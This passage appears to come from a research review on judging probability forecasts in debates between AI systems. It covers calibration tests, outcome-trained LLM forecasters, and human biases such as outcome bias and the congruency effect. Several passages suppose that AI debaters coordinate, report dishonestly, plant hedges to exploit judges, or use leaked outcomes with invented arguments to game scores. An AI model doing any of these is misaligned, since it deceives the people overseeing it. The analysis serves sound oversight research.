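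*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends calibration to compare experts. Its test checks each pair of forecasts separately, for example all the months in which one expert gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and the other gave 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the disagreement continues, at least one expert must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the other does. An ignorant expert fails for all but a "category one" set of true processes, which is small in a topological sense but not necessarily improbable. This failure takes a finite time, but there may be no fixed limit on how long.

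All of this assumes that one of the experts knows the truth. If neither does, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test still picks one of them. In Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version, two ignorant experts almost never both pass, but some experts who know the truth fail. The experts must also randomise independently, because two who coordinate their random choices can behave like a single expert and both pass.

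A contest between two debaters meets these conditions only in part. The debaters answer the same questions, and organisers can make them commit to their numbers at the same time. But often neither debater will know the target probability, so comparing them shows only which was less wrong. The debaters may also be copies of one model, which would tend to make the same mistakes and could learn to coordinate. If both say 70% when the evidence supports 50%, comparing them won't reveal the error. The theorems also assume that the informed expert reports honestly, which a debater has no reason to do if the prize goes to whoever wins more questions. Most importantly, the theorems apply to long series of forecasts, and the outcome of a single debate still moves a grader only from 50% to 54% or 43%.

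### Training on outcomes without a judge

When many outcomes are available, developers can train a model on them without a debate or a judge. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events that had already resolved. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date. It reasoned through each question eight times, giving a probability each time. A proper scoring rule graded each probability against the outcome, and training reinforced the attempts that scored better than the average of the eight, without anyone assessing the reasoning.

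On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. A forecaster who always gave 28.5%, the rate at which the events happened, would have scored 0.204. Training with the logarithmic score did about as well (0.165) and produced the best calibration, cutting the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 11 percentage points to 4.

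Any one of these training steps can push the model the wrong way. If the right answer is 70% and the event happens, the step most encourages the highest of the eight forecasts, even if it was 99%. The method relies on these errors averaging out over thousands of steps. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this noise impairs learning, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model trained on the correct answers. For another copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 70 became 100 seven times in ten. After 512 examples, the first copy answered correctly about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A copy rewarded only for using the right format reached 67.5%, so at this scale training on noisy outcomes was worse than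 training with no information about the answers.

Levy also tried training on real resolved questions, and the models learned to answer 50% to everything. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that a flaw in the training method had weakened these results. The method divided the rewards for each question by their spread. With two forecasts of 70% and 80%, every win then earns the same reward, so training pushes a model that should answer 70% towards 80% seven times in ten. This is the same mistake as counting wins instead of adding up scores. Turtel and colleagues skipped that step and had many more questions, which probably explains much of their greater success.

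Levy preferred to replace outcomes with prices from Polymarket, a prediction market. A price of 70 cents can be read as a probability of 70 percent and is available at once. After training on 512 markets, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A market price could likewise serve as a provisional target for grading two debaters on the day of the debate. The grade would measure agreement with traders, who may be wrong, and would be useless if the debaters knew something the traders didn't.

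### Questions that outcomes can't settle in time

These methods work for questions that are numerous, clearly worded and quick to resolve. Turtel and colleagues used events 7 to 90 days away and excluded any question without an unambiguous answer. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 candidate questions and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and any that might be ambiguous, poor or hard to resolve. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Gathering that many is feasible for elections, economic statistics and court rulings over the next few months, and there is little reason to prefer a human judge's verdict to a few thousand outcomes.

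Some questions never resolve. There may only ever be evidence, and never a definite answer, about whether a drug failed because its dose was too low or whether a different research plan would have worked better. Conditional questions resolve only if somebody meets the condition. If A and B disagree about whether a higher dose of pelacarsen would protect the heart, and no company pays for the trial, there will be no outcome to score. If each condition had a one-in-ten chance of being met, organisers would need to ask 5,200 questions to get 520 usable answers. Those answers could also be unrepresentative, since companies tend to run the trials they expect to succeed.

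Other questions resolve too late. Pelacarsen's trial took seven years, and a company deciding whether to start such a trial needs the probability before it begins. For the most serious risks, even the eventual outcome would be weak evidence about which debater was closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics ended with a median probability of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group ended with 20%. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, someone who began with even odds on which group was right should multiply the odds in favour of the sceptics by 0.9988/0.80, which raises their credence in the sceptics from 50% to 56%.

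## How people grade a forecast once the outcome is known

People who know how an event turned out often confuse the outcome with the correctness of the forecast. They consider the stated number, but they give too much weight to whether the event the forecaster named happened. The failed pelacarsen trial is only modest evidence against A's 70% chance of success, but many people would simply say that A was wrong. Fewer would probably say so if A had described the same forecast as a 30% chance of failure.

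### One forecast in two wordings

The main evidence comes from Saiwing Yeung's seven experiments in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*. In the first, 112 Americans imagined that a fellow student had predicted the outcome of a football game between universities A and B. Half read that the student gave University A a 70% chance of winning, and the other half that the student gave University B a 30% chance. B won. College football games don't end in ties, so the two predictions are equivalent and have the same Brier score, 0.49. Yet 51.8% of those who read about A's 70% called the prediction wrong, compared with 21.4% of those who read about B's 30%. The two groups' average accuracy ratings on a nine-point scale were 3.34 and 4.91, respectively.

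Yeung named this the congruency effect. People rate a forecast as more accurate when the event it names happens, whatever probability the forecaster gave. This differs from the mistake of treating a probability as a yes or no. Someone who takes "B has a 30% chance" to mean "B won't win" should call the forecast wrong when B wins, but nearly four in five people did not call it wrong.

The effect also appeared in other settings. In Beijing, 75 people read a basketball version and gave average ratings of 4.00 and 5.55, although the shares who called the prediction wrong (32% and 16%) did not differ significantly. Yeung also asked new American participants whether the prediction was right, in case the word "wrong" had influenced the first group. When the student had given the winner a 30% chance, 55% said the prediction was right, even though the student had thought the other team would probably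 win. When the student had given the loser a 70% chance, only 21% said it was right.

In an election experiment, people rated a polling company's forecast higher when its wording matched what happened, whether it named the winning or the losing party. They rated the forecast 4.32 when it was described as giving the winning party a 20% chance of winning or the losing party a 20% chance of losing. The rating was 2.42 when the same forecast was described as an 80% chance of the winning party losing or the losing party winning.

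In the fourth experiment, each person rated one forecast under both possible outcomes. A student had predicted either a 70% chance that a proposal would pass or a 30% chance that it would fail. The table shows ratings on a seven-point scale, averaged over the people who read each outcome first and those who read it second. The last column weights these ratings by how often each outcome would occur if 70% were the target probability.

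| Forecast | Rating if the proposal passed | Rating if it failed | Average if the target is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70% chance that it will pass" | 5.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| "30% chance that it will fail" | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

People did use the number. When the named event happened, they rated the forecast higher if the student had given it a 70% chance than if the student had given it 30%. But with the second wording, a 30% chance that the proposal would fail, the effect of the number cancelled the effect of whether the named event happened, so the outcome made no difference to the rating. Under either wording, the forecast's Brier score was much better if the proposal passed (0.09) than if it failed (0.49).

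A listener might have some reason to treat the two wordings differently. A student who chooses to mention B's 30% chance may be hinting that B is stronger than people think, and would then deserve a little credit when B wins. Yeung acknowledges that a speaker's choice of wording can carry information, but still considers the inconsistency a problem. In a debate, a judge could learn little from such a hint, because debaters choose their wording to win.

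In the last experiment, 115 people rated an election forecast in one wording. Yeung then showed them the other wording and explained why it was equivalent. About three-quarters agreed the two were logically the same. The participants then rated the original forecast again, and the gap between the groups shrank from 1.22 points to 0.70 on a seven-point scale. More than half didn't change their rating. Participants also thought the wording would influence a friend more than it had influenced them. Some may have kept their first rating just to be consistent, but explaining the equivalence wasn't enough to remove the effect.

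### Choosing between two analysts

Like a debate judge, the 85 people in Yeung's fifth experiment compared two forecasters. They imagined grading two analysts at an investment firm. One had given an 80% chance that a company would go public, and the other had given a 15% chance that it wouldn't. The company didn't go public. The second analyst's forecast amounts to an 85% chance of going public, so it was further from the outcome, with a Brier score of 0.85² = 0.7225 against 0.8² = 0.64 for the first. Each analyst had also made two other predictions, one of which came true. When asked who had made the better predictions, 56 people (65.9%) chose the second analyst.

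Nearly all of this preference came from the 44 people who read about the second analyst first, 35 of whom chose that analyst. The 41 who read about the other analyst first split almost evenly, 21 to 20. Yeung hadn't planned this comparison, so the pattern needs a new test, but it suggests that the order of speeches could affect how people later grade a debate.

More numerate participants chose the analyst with the better score more often. Of the 32 people who answered six or seven of eight numeracy questions correctly, 18 (56%) chose that analyst, compared with 11 of the other 53 (21%). Even the more numerate group did little better than chance, though a difference of five percentage points is easy to overlook. Participants' views about which analyst was more confident had no detectable connection with their choice.

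Suppose A had described the pelacarsen forecast as "a 30% chance that it fails" and B had said "a 40% chance that it works". After the failure, some graders would probably prefer A because A named what happened, even though B's forecast implied a 60% chance of failure and was much closer to the outcome. It is hard to predict how many would, because the Brier scores, 0.49 for A and 0.16 for B, are much further apart than those of Yeung's analysts.

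Debaters have to choose their wording before they know the outcome. If the proposal in the fourth experiment really had a 70% chance of passing, a student who expected ratings like those in the table would do better to talk about passing (4.8) than about failing (3.9). Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince found a similar advantage for high numbers in *Is a 70% Forecast More Accurate Than a 30% Forecast?* (2016). People thought a forecaster who gave a team a 70% chance of winning was more confident, thorough and trustworthy than one who gave it 30%, and they judged the prediction more accurate. A 30% forecast can reflect just as much analysis, and giving one team a 30% chance of winning is the same as giving the other team 70%.

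Part of the reason may be that people assume a more confident adviser is on the right side more often, as Price et al. (2004) propose. But in Palmeira and Heath (2025), *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was very certain.

### Ranges and their edges

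Some forecasts give a range for a quantity, such as how much a drug will reduce heart attacks. In Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), *The boundary effect*, people graded such ranges almost as if the edges separated true from false. In one experiment, a geologist predicted with 50% probability that a flood would extend 4–7 km from a river, and another predicted with 90% probability that it would extend 2–9 km. Both forecasts could express the same beliefs, since a bell curve centred on 5.5 km with a standard deviation of about 2.2 km fits both. The flood then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the version. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), people rated the wide range 6.06 on average and the narrow one 3.17.

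The first geologist had stated 50%, meaning that the flood was as likely to fall outside the range as inside it, so a miss was no surprise. The participants had noticed the percentages, since 87% of them considered the second geologist more certain, but they still graded each range by whether it contained the outcome.

When the outcome fell inside a forecast range, its position within the range hardly affected people's ratings. In one experiment, a hydrologist predicted that a lake would most likely rise by 20–60 cm. People rated the forecast about equally correct whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, and much less correct at 70 cm. Their trust in the hydrologist's future forecasts followed the same pattern. In another experiment, one geologist predicted that a flood would extend 2–8 km, most likely 5 km, and another predicted 5–7 km, most likely 6 km. When the flood extended 8 km, people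 rated the first forecast better, although the second's most likely value was closer to the truth. The effect was no weaker among more numerate people.

Teigen and colleagues point out that "how correct was it?" has no single right answer, and that researchers also commonly count every outcome inside a range as a hit. But a grader who does that without considering the width or the stated probability gives forecasters a reason to widen their ranges. Before the outcome is known, forecasters have a reason to narrow them instead. When two geologists gave ranges for a lava flow without stating probabilities, 87% of people thought the one with the narrow range had the more advanced prediction model. After the lava had flowed past that range, they rated the geologist with the wide range as more correct.

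People don't treat a number given with "can" as a strict maximum. When participants were given a range of 20–60 cm and asked to fill in how far the lake "can" rise, most wrote 60 cm. They judged that statement reasonably correct even when the lake rose by 70 cm. A debater who says that a drug "can" cut heart attacks by 20% is therefore less likely to be judged wrong than one who gives 20% as a maximum.

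### The wrong side of maybe

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and the journalist Dan Gardner use the term "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" for the mistake of calling a forecast wrong just because the less likely outcome occurred. The 2016 US presidential election is the standard example. According to Mic's *2016 election forecasters*, Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning and Donald Trump 28.6%. Trump won, and many people concluded that the forecasters had failed. Gardner replied in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse* that nobody could be sure of that, even for forecasters who had given Trump a 10% or 20% chance. He recalled that the former Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin "almost had to pound the table" to make policymakers understand that an 80% chance that something will happen leaves a 20% chance that it won't.

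Prediction markets gave a 75% chance that the Supreme Court would overturn the Affordable Care Act. When the Court upheld it, commentators declared the markets wrong. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that an outcome can show a forecast to be wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

An outcome can be strong evidence against a probability forecast without logically contradicting it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016) contrasted Silver, who put Clinton's probability of winning in the low 70s, with Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium, who put it over 99%. Trump's victory was logically compatible with both forecasts, but Silver had given it at least 28 times the probability that Wang had. Someone who began with even odds between the two forecasts should therefore have ended about 97% in favour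 of Silver's. Starting from even odds between Silver's forecast and a plain 50%, the same person should have moved only to 64% in favour of 50%. The election was strong evidence against Wang's forecast and weak evidence against Silver's, and calling both "wrong" hides that difference. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) more usefully judged some forecasters "less wrong" than others.

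People make a related mistake with forecasts that contain no probabilities. In an experiment by Naborn (2024) and Jonathan Bogard, one pundit predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points and another that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The first pundit missed the margin by 6 points and the second by only 4, but people preferred the first, who had picked the winner. The preference weakened when the predictions were about a game's half-time score, where being ahead matters less.

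People also care a lot about being exactly right. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) describes Berkeley Dietvorst's 16 studies of numerical predictions, in which satisfaction fell sharply between a perfect prediction and a slightly wrong one, then much more slowly as the error grew. A forecast of 70% can never exactly match a yes-or-no outcome, while 100% does whenever the event happens. The studies didn't test probabilities, but if the same preference applies to them, people would favour the forecaster who says 100%.

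### Good decisions with bad results

A forecast usually supports a decision, and people let outcomes influence how they grade decisions too. Psychologists call this outcome bias when people give the outcome more weight than it deserves. In the first experiment of the classic study, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

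*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Success raised the rating by 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and by 0.77 when the patient had. The large sample leaves little doubt that outcomes affect these ratings. But *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce a related finding, an outcome bias in judgments of how ethical a decision was.

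The two studies found different views on whether outcomes should count when people judge a decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said outcomes should not count, though all seven had shown the bias. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). Many more people, most of the remaining participants, said that outcomes should count.

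### When an outcome is fair evidence

People who grade a forecast by its outcome have a reasonable defence, because the outcome can be evidence about information they never saw. Baron and Hershey themselves distinguish what only the decision-maker knew from what the evaluator also knew. If a physician may have seen warning signs that the evaluator doesn't know about, a patient's death is evidence that the physician ignored them. The defence is especially strong in debate, because debaters usually know more than the judge. If A's forecast for pelacarsen relied on private calculations, the drug's failure is some evidence that the calculations were bad.

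It is hard to measure how much of the reaction this justifies. Suppose 6% of a careful physician's patients die in the operation and 12% of a careless one's do, and an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that this physician is careless. A death should raise that to 33%, but a survival should lower it only to 19%, so reasonable evaluators would change their opinion almost entirely in response to deaths. The original heart experiment and the replication both show that outcomes affect people's ratings. But neither had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so they can't show whether ratings changed mainly after deaths or how much of the change was reasonable.

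Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles can much better separate the justified effect of knowing an outcome from the unjustified effect. The experimenters told 40 students that a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, that a fair roulette wheel decided the result, and that the man knew nothing they didn't. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students gave his decision to gamble an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They could learn nothing about his reasoning from the wheel's result, so none of the 14-point difference was justified. The result affected ratings even when he turned down the gamble. Taking the $200 got 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

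In another experiment, students tended to become more willing to rely on a classmate after a mistake that won and less willing after a sensible choice that lost. They imagined that the classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for every red card drawn. The classmate first drew from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then put the card back and switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. If every share of red cards in the mystery deck was equally likely at the start, a red card raises the chance of another red from that deck to 2/3, and a black card lowers it to 1/3. Switching to the half-red deck was therefore a mistake after a red card and sensible after a black one. When both cards were red, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and one became less willing. When both were black, three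 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Yeung's experiments isolate a different error. Both groups in the football experiment saw the same forecast, worded differently, and the same result, so any reasonable updating should have affected them equally. The 30-point difference in how many people called the prediction wrong must therefore be a mistake, apart from any effect of what the wording might hint at. However, this difference doesn't show how many people would have called the prediction wrong if they had weighed the outcome properly.

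Naborn and Bogard tested whether grading by outcomes identifies good forecasters, using a simulated tournament based on professional American football forecasts. Forecasters who had picked the winner of a game were about 4% less likely to pick the winner of the next one than forecasters who had come closer to the margin of victory. People who prefer forecasters who picked the winner, because they expect them to pick more winners, would have done slightly better with those who came closer to the margin.

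### Three ways an outcome can affect a debate

Most debates end before anyone knows the outcome. A judge who heard A and B while the pelacarsen trial was running could misread their numbers or fall for a vivid story, but couldn't treat the outcome as proof of who was right, because it wasn't known yet. That mistake can happen later, in at least three ways. Nobody seems to have tested these in debates between AI systems, so what follows is an inference from the studies above.

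The first is feedback to judges. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate, which is good practice for questions about short stories. With forecasts, a judge who correctly sided with 70% would see the event fail to happen three times in ten, and might each time trust that debater less or distrust the kind of evidence that debater used. Debaters who keep their identities between debates would gain by protecting their reputations in ways that don't make their forecasts more accurate. They could mention both the 70% chance of success and the 30% chance of failure, then remind the judge afterwards of whichever matched the outcome. They could also give wide ranges, or talk about what a drug "can" do.

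Two of these incentives conflict. Judges who give a verdict before the outcome see a narrow range as more expert, but judges who receive feedback see a wide one as more correct. A debater trained only on verdicts would therefore tend to sound too precise. If training also rewarded keeping the judge's trust later, the debater might learn to emphasize a narrow range and mention a wider one inconspicuously, so that it could point to the wider one if the outcome fell outside the narrow one.

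Organisers can also use resolved questions to grade the judges or the debaters. A computer that applies a proper scoring rule won't commit the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy, which is treating a forecast as wrong because the less likely outcome happened. A person who reviews old verdicts may commit it, and so will any organiser who reports only how often a judge was on the right side of 50%. Like a yes-or-no verdict, that measure gives a judge the same credit for 70% as for 99%, even when 70% is the better estimate. Debaters rewarded by it would care only about getting the judge onto the more likely side of 50%.

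Rankings based on a few questions reward exaggeration even when the scoring rule is proper. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* notes that the best performers on a single question are "invariably overconfident". Suppose 32 debaters each answer five yes-or-no questions using only 0% and 100%, and no two give the same set of answers. Five questions have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of outcomes, so exactly one debater must get a perfect score. That debater may know nothing about the questions but will still finish ahead of anyone who honestly reported 70%. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that the winner of a large tournament need not be among its most accurate forecasters, even when the scoring favours the more accurate of any two contestants. Developers who kept only the top debater from each round of training would therefore be selecting for exaggeration.

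Researchers may hold debates about past events so that they can score hundreds of forecasts at once instead of waiting years. A judge who already knows how pelacarsen's trial ended has to work out what the evidence supported beforehand, which people find difficult. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, who told people how a situation had ended and asked what probability others without that knowledge would have given that outcome. They gave higher probabilities than people without that knowledge actually did. This hindsight bias would pull a judge's estimate for pelacarsen below 70% before either debater had spoken.

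Knowing the outcome may also change which arguments seem important. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, students gave more weight to the reasons for a physician's choice when it had turned out well, but not when the patient had made the choice or when it was about a diagnostic test. In a debate about pelacarsen, B could exploit this by listing every real early sign of trouble and arguing that careful observers should have expected the failure. A could list just as many encouraging signs, but the judge would know that they hadn't led to success.

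Hiding the outcome from the judge solves only part of the problem if the debaters know it. An AI system trained on text from after the trial may have read that the drug failed, and could argue for a 5% chance of success using evidence that supported 70% at the time. Its Brier score would be 0.0025, against 0.49 for the honest forecast, and lower scores are better. Training on such scores would reward the debater for remembering the result and inventing a plausible argument for it, which wouldn't help it forecast a trial that hasn't finished.

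## Formats and training that help judges

Researchers have tested ways to prevent several of these errors, mostly with weather forecasts, elections and medical tests. None of the experiments in this section had a person judge a debate between two AIs, so even if a remedy worked where it was tested, it is uncertain how much it would help in a debate.

### Wording the forecast

The simplest remedy is to state both probabilities, as in "a 70% chance that the drug works and a 30% chance that it doesn't". In weather forecasts, this is meant to stop people from reading the chance of rain as the share of the day or region that will get rain. Susan Joslyn and her colleagues tested it in 2009 in three experiments with more than 450 college students in the rainy Pacific Northwest, according to the University of Washington. In the first experiment, each student saw a chance of rain with an icon, such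 as a cloud, a pie chart or a bar graph. Only 43% recognised that the forecast didn't tell them how long or over how much of the region it would rain. In the third, some students saw the usual forecast, some saw it with a pie chart, and some also read the chance of no rain. Students who read the chance of no rain were significantly less likely to make a mistake, but only 52% of all the students in that experiment answered correctly.

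Joslyn and Savelli explain in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* that the phrase works by ruling out the wrong interpretation. Someone who thinks a 20% chance of rain means it will certainly rain in 20% of the region can't make sense of an 80% chance of no rain. A judge who thinks 70% is the share of patients who benefit from pelacarsen should have the same difficulty with "a 30% chance that the trial shows no benefit".

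Stating both sides might also help with two errors that Joslyn didn't test. It reminds a judge who hears 70% as "yes" that failure is possible. It could also stop debaters from exploiting the congruency effect by choosing which event to name. But some of that effect remained in Yeung's last experiment even after people had seen both wordings, so stating both sides would probably only reduce it.

Naming the reference class has weaker experimental support. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend it, but their Prozac story is one doctor's experience, and *Not as gloomy as we thought* describes the gains from earlier attempts as slight, if any. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, prefers "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" to "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the first version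 names the group. In a debate, the main benefit would be that debaters who must each name the event and the reference class would find out whether they actually disagree.

Telling people that a specific misreading is wrong may work better than giving them a definition. Joslyn and Savelli cite an experiment on the hurricane "cone of uncertainty", a widening shape on a map that shows where the storm's centre may go. Many people think it shows the storm growing. Fewer thought so after reading that the width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm". Similarly, a debater could write that 70% is not the share of patients who will benefit.

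Debaters who use words such as "likely" should put a number before the word. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites evidence that people agree more closely on what the combined expression means when the number comes first.

### Counting cases

People often ignore base rates when they combine evidence. Suppose 60% of comparable drugs succeed in phase 3, half of the successful ones had a strong early result, and 32% of the unsuccessful ones did too. Given a strong early result, the chance of success is

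0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.32) = 0.30 / 0.428, or 70%.

Natural frequencies give the same information in the form of case counts. Of 1,000 drugs, 600 succeed, and 300 of these had a strong early result. The other 400 fail, and 128 of these also had one. So 300 of the 428 drugs with a strong early result succeed. The base rate is already in the counts, so the judge doesn't have to multiply anything.

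*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports a meta-analysis in which replacing probabilities with natural frequencies, or counts of cases, raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 38.8% of managers' answers were correct with natural frequencies and 19.7% with percentages. These are large improvements, but most answers were still wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that this was partly because many people turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. Debaters should therefore do the calculation in counts and give the judge the final count, such as "300 of 428".

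The problems in these studies had undisputed numbers and one correct answer. Debaters will dispute the numbers, but if they use counts, the judge can see where they disagree. If B cites a second early result, A can raise the question of independence in a form the judge can follow, by asking how many of the 300 successes and 128 failures also had that result.

A complete diagram for ten yes-or-no clues would have 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 end points, too many to read. The judge needs only two, the successes and failures that match every clue. Percentages can be easier than natural frequencies when the question is how often two things happen together. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which percentages worked better in three of five displays for such questions.

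One experiment suggests that counts may work badly when presented with a narrative. Dieckmann gave each of 305 people in Oregon an invented intelligence report about a possible terrorist attack. The report put the chance of an attack at 5% or 20%, in one of several formats, with or without a narrative of the evidence. The table shows the average risk ratings, from 0 to 10, for two of the formats.

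| Format | Narrative? | Rating at the lower probability | Rating at the higher probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | No | 3.85 | 4.75 | 0.90 |
| Count out of 100 | No | 4.05 | 5.17 | 1.12 |
| Percentage | Yes | 4.20 | 5.40 | 1.20 |
| Count out of 100 | Yes | 5.24 | 5.32 | 0.08 |

With a narrative, readers seemed to respond to the percentages but hardly at all to the counts. But each average came from only about 20 people. The last two increases differ by 1.12, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.17, so it could easily be chance. The pattern still fits the earlier finding that "20 out of 100" patients frightened clinicians more than "20%".

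Less numerate readers also rated the report with counts as more useful and trustworthy when the stated probability was low, but they didn't use counts more consistently. So organisers shouldn't choose a format by asking judges which they prefer. A reasonable compromise is to state the forecast as a percentage and use counts to show how the debater reached it.

### The chance of winning and the size of the win

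A forecaster can give a candidate's chance of winning or expected share of the vote. The chance of winning depends on both the expected share and the uncertainty around it. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 52% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of winning is 84%, because a 50% share is one standard deviation below the centre. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the chance is 69%.

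People are bad at converting between a candidate's chance of winning and predicted share of the vote, in both directions. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, asked 1,244 Americans about published forecasts of the 2016 presidential election. People who saw Clinton's chance of winning, 75% on average, estimated that the same forecaster predicted a 60.6% share of the vote for her, when the forecaster had predicted 52.5%. People who saw the predicted share estimated her chance of winning at 59%, when the forecaster had put it at 74%.

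Election forecasts depend on assumptions that respondents didn't know, so Urminsky and colleagues also ran a test without that problem. They described a jar of 99 red and green marbles, with every possible number of red ones equally likely. A statistician draws 20 marbles, putting each one back before drawing the next. If 14 are red, the statistician should expect 36 more red marbles than green in the jar and be 96% sure that red is in the majority. Participants earned money for accuracy, but those shown the chance of a red majority still overestimated red's margin, and those shown the margin underestimated the chance.

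The format also affected bets on a one-sided basketball game. People bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on the underdog if they saw the chance of winning, and $1.62 more if they saw the predicted margin. For a close game, the format made no significant difference.

These results bear on a dispute about whether forecasts discourage voting. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes argued in 2020 that probability forecasts make people too certain of the result, confuse many of them and reduce turnout. Nate Silver objected that people in their experiment were underconfident. The same person can fit both descriptions by hearing "75%", putting the chance at only 65%, and still imagining a landslide. Urminsky disputed the turnout claim because his own studies found no significant effect on people's intention to vote. Messing and his co-authors answered that 93% of people in their first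 study said they would vote, which left little room for an effect, and that turnout did fall in a game where voting cost something. Debate judges don't vote, so the important point for them is that both teams agree people who see a high chance imagine too large a margin.

In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested a real forecast on 2,934 people just before the 2022 French presidential election. Participants saw predicted vote shares, each candidate's chance of reaching the second round, a verbal description of that chance, a combination of these, or no forecast. Those who saw no forecast tended to overestimate the candidates' vote shares. Seeing only the predicted vote shares lowered people's estimates of Emmanuel Macron's share by nearly 5 points, which made them more accurate. Seeing only the probabilities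 raised the estimates by a similar amount, making them less accurate than those of people who saw no forecast. When people saw both, the effects cancelled out.

When people had to name the two candidates who would reach the second round, however, neither format alone improved their answers significantly, but the two together did (p = .004). Each format helped most with the question it was designed to answer.

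Something similar could happen in a drug debate. If the expected cut in heart attacks is 5%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, there is a 70% chance that the drug prevents any heart attacks. A debater who says "a 70% chance" and one who says "about a 5% cut" may hold the same view, but a judge could easily think the first is much more optimistic. Both debaters should give both numbers, starting with the chance, because the judge has to report a probability.

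### Pictures

A picture can help a judge combine evidence, but it can also hide a forecast's uncertainty. According to a meta-analysis that Fenwick and colleagues cite, adding a visual aid raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% for problems stated as probabilities, and from 24% to 47% for problems stated as natural frequencies. One common aid is the icon array, a grid in which each symbol stands for one case. For a 70% forecast, seven out of ten symbols would be coloured in.

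In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found medical information easier to understand as icons than as written frequencies. They also distinguished better between two conditions with different probabilities when they saw icons. Their average ratings of the probability of illness after a test differed by 1.31 points with icons and 0.47 with written frequencies. Realistic drawings seem to add nothing. In experiments that Fenwick and colleagues describe, diagrams helped only when they made clear which cases belonged to which group.

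*The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* describes the results of studies on visualizations as mixed. Medical students did very well when the diagram already contained all the relevant numbers and they only had to find the right one. With one type of diagram, they solved 73% of problems with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies. This supports having the debaters fill in the diagram, though ordinary judges may lack the students' background.

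Joslyn and Savelli give the best evidence against using pictures to show uncertainty. In an earlier experiment, they used one bracket to show the range that had an 80% chance of containing the next day's high temperature, and another for the night's low. Although a key explained the brackets, 36% of people mistook the top of one for the daytime high and the bottom of the other for the night-time low. Broken lines, blurred ends and a more prominent key didn't help. When Joslyn and Savelli replaced the picture with text, 94% of people identified the temperatures correctly. In another study they cite, a third of professional weather forecasters made a similar mistake, reading darker colours on a map as more rain when the colours showed a higher probability of rain.

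A judge could likewise misread a bar showing the plausible effects of pelacarsen as the range from the patient who benefits least to the one who benefits most. Stating a simple forecast or range in a sentence is safer.

Quantile dotplots are more promising for quantities. The designer divides the forecast into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each, so with 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. If 14 dots lie on the side where the drug prevents heart attacks, the chance of some benefit is 70%, and the position of the dots shows how large the benefit might be. In an experiment with bus arrival times, people who saw dotplots or curves of cumulative probability made the best decisions overall about when to be at the stop. However, a written probability did about as well in some conditions, and the study did not include debaters arguing for different arrival times.

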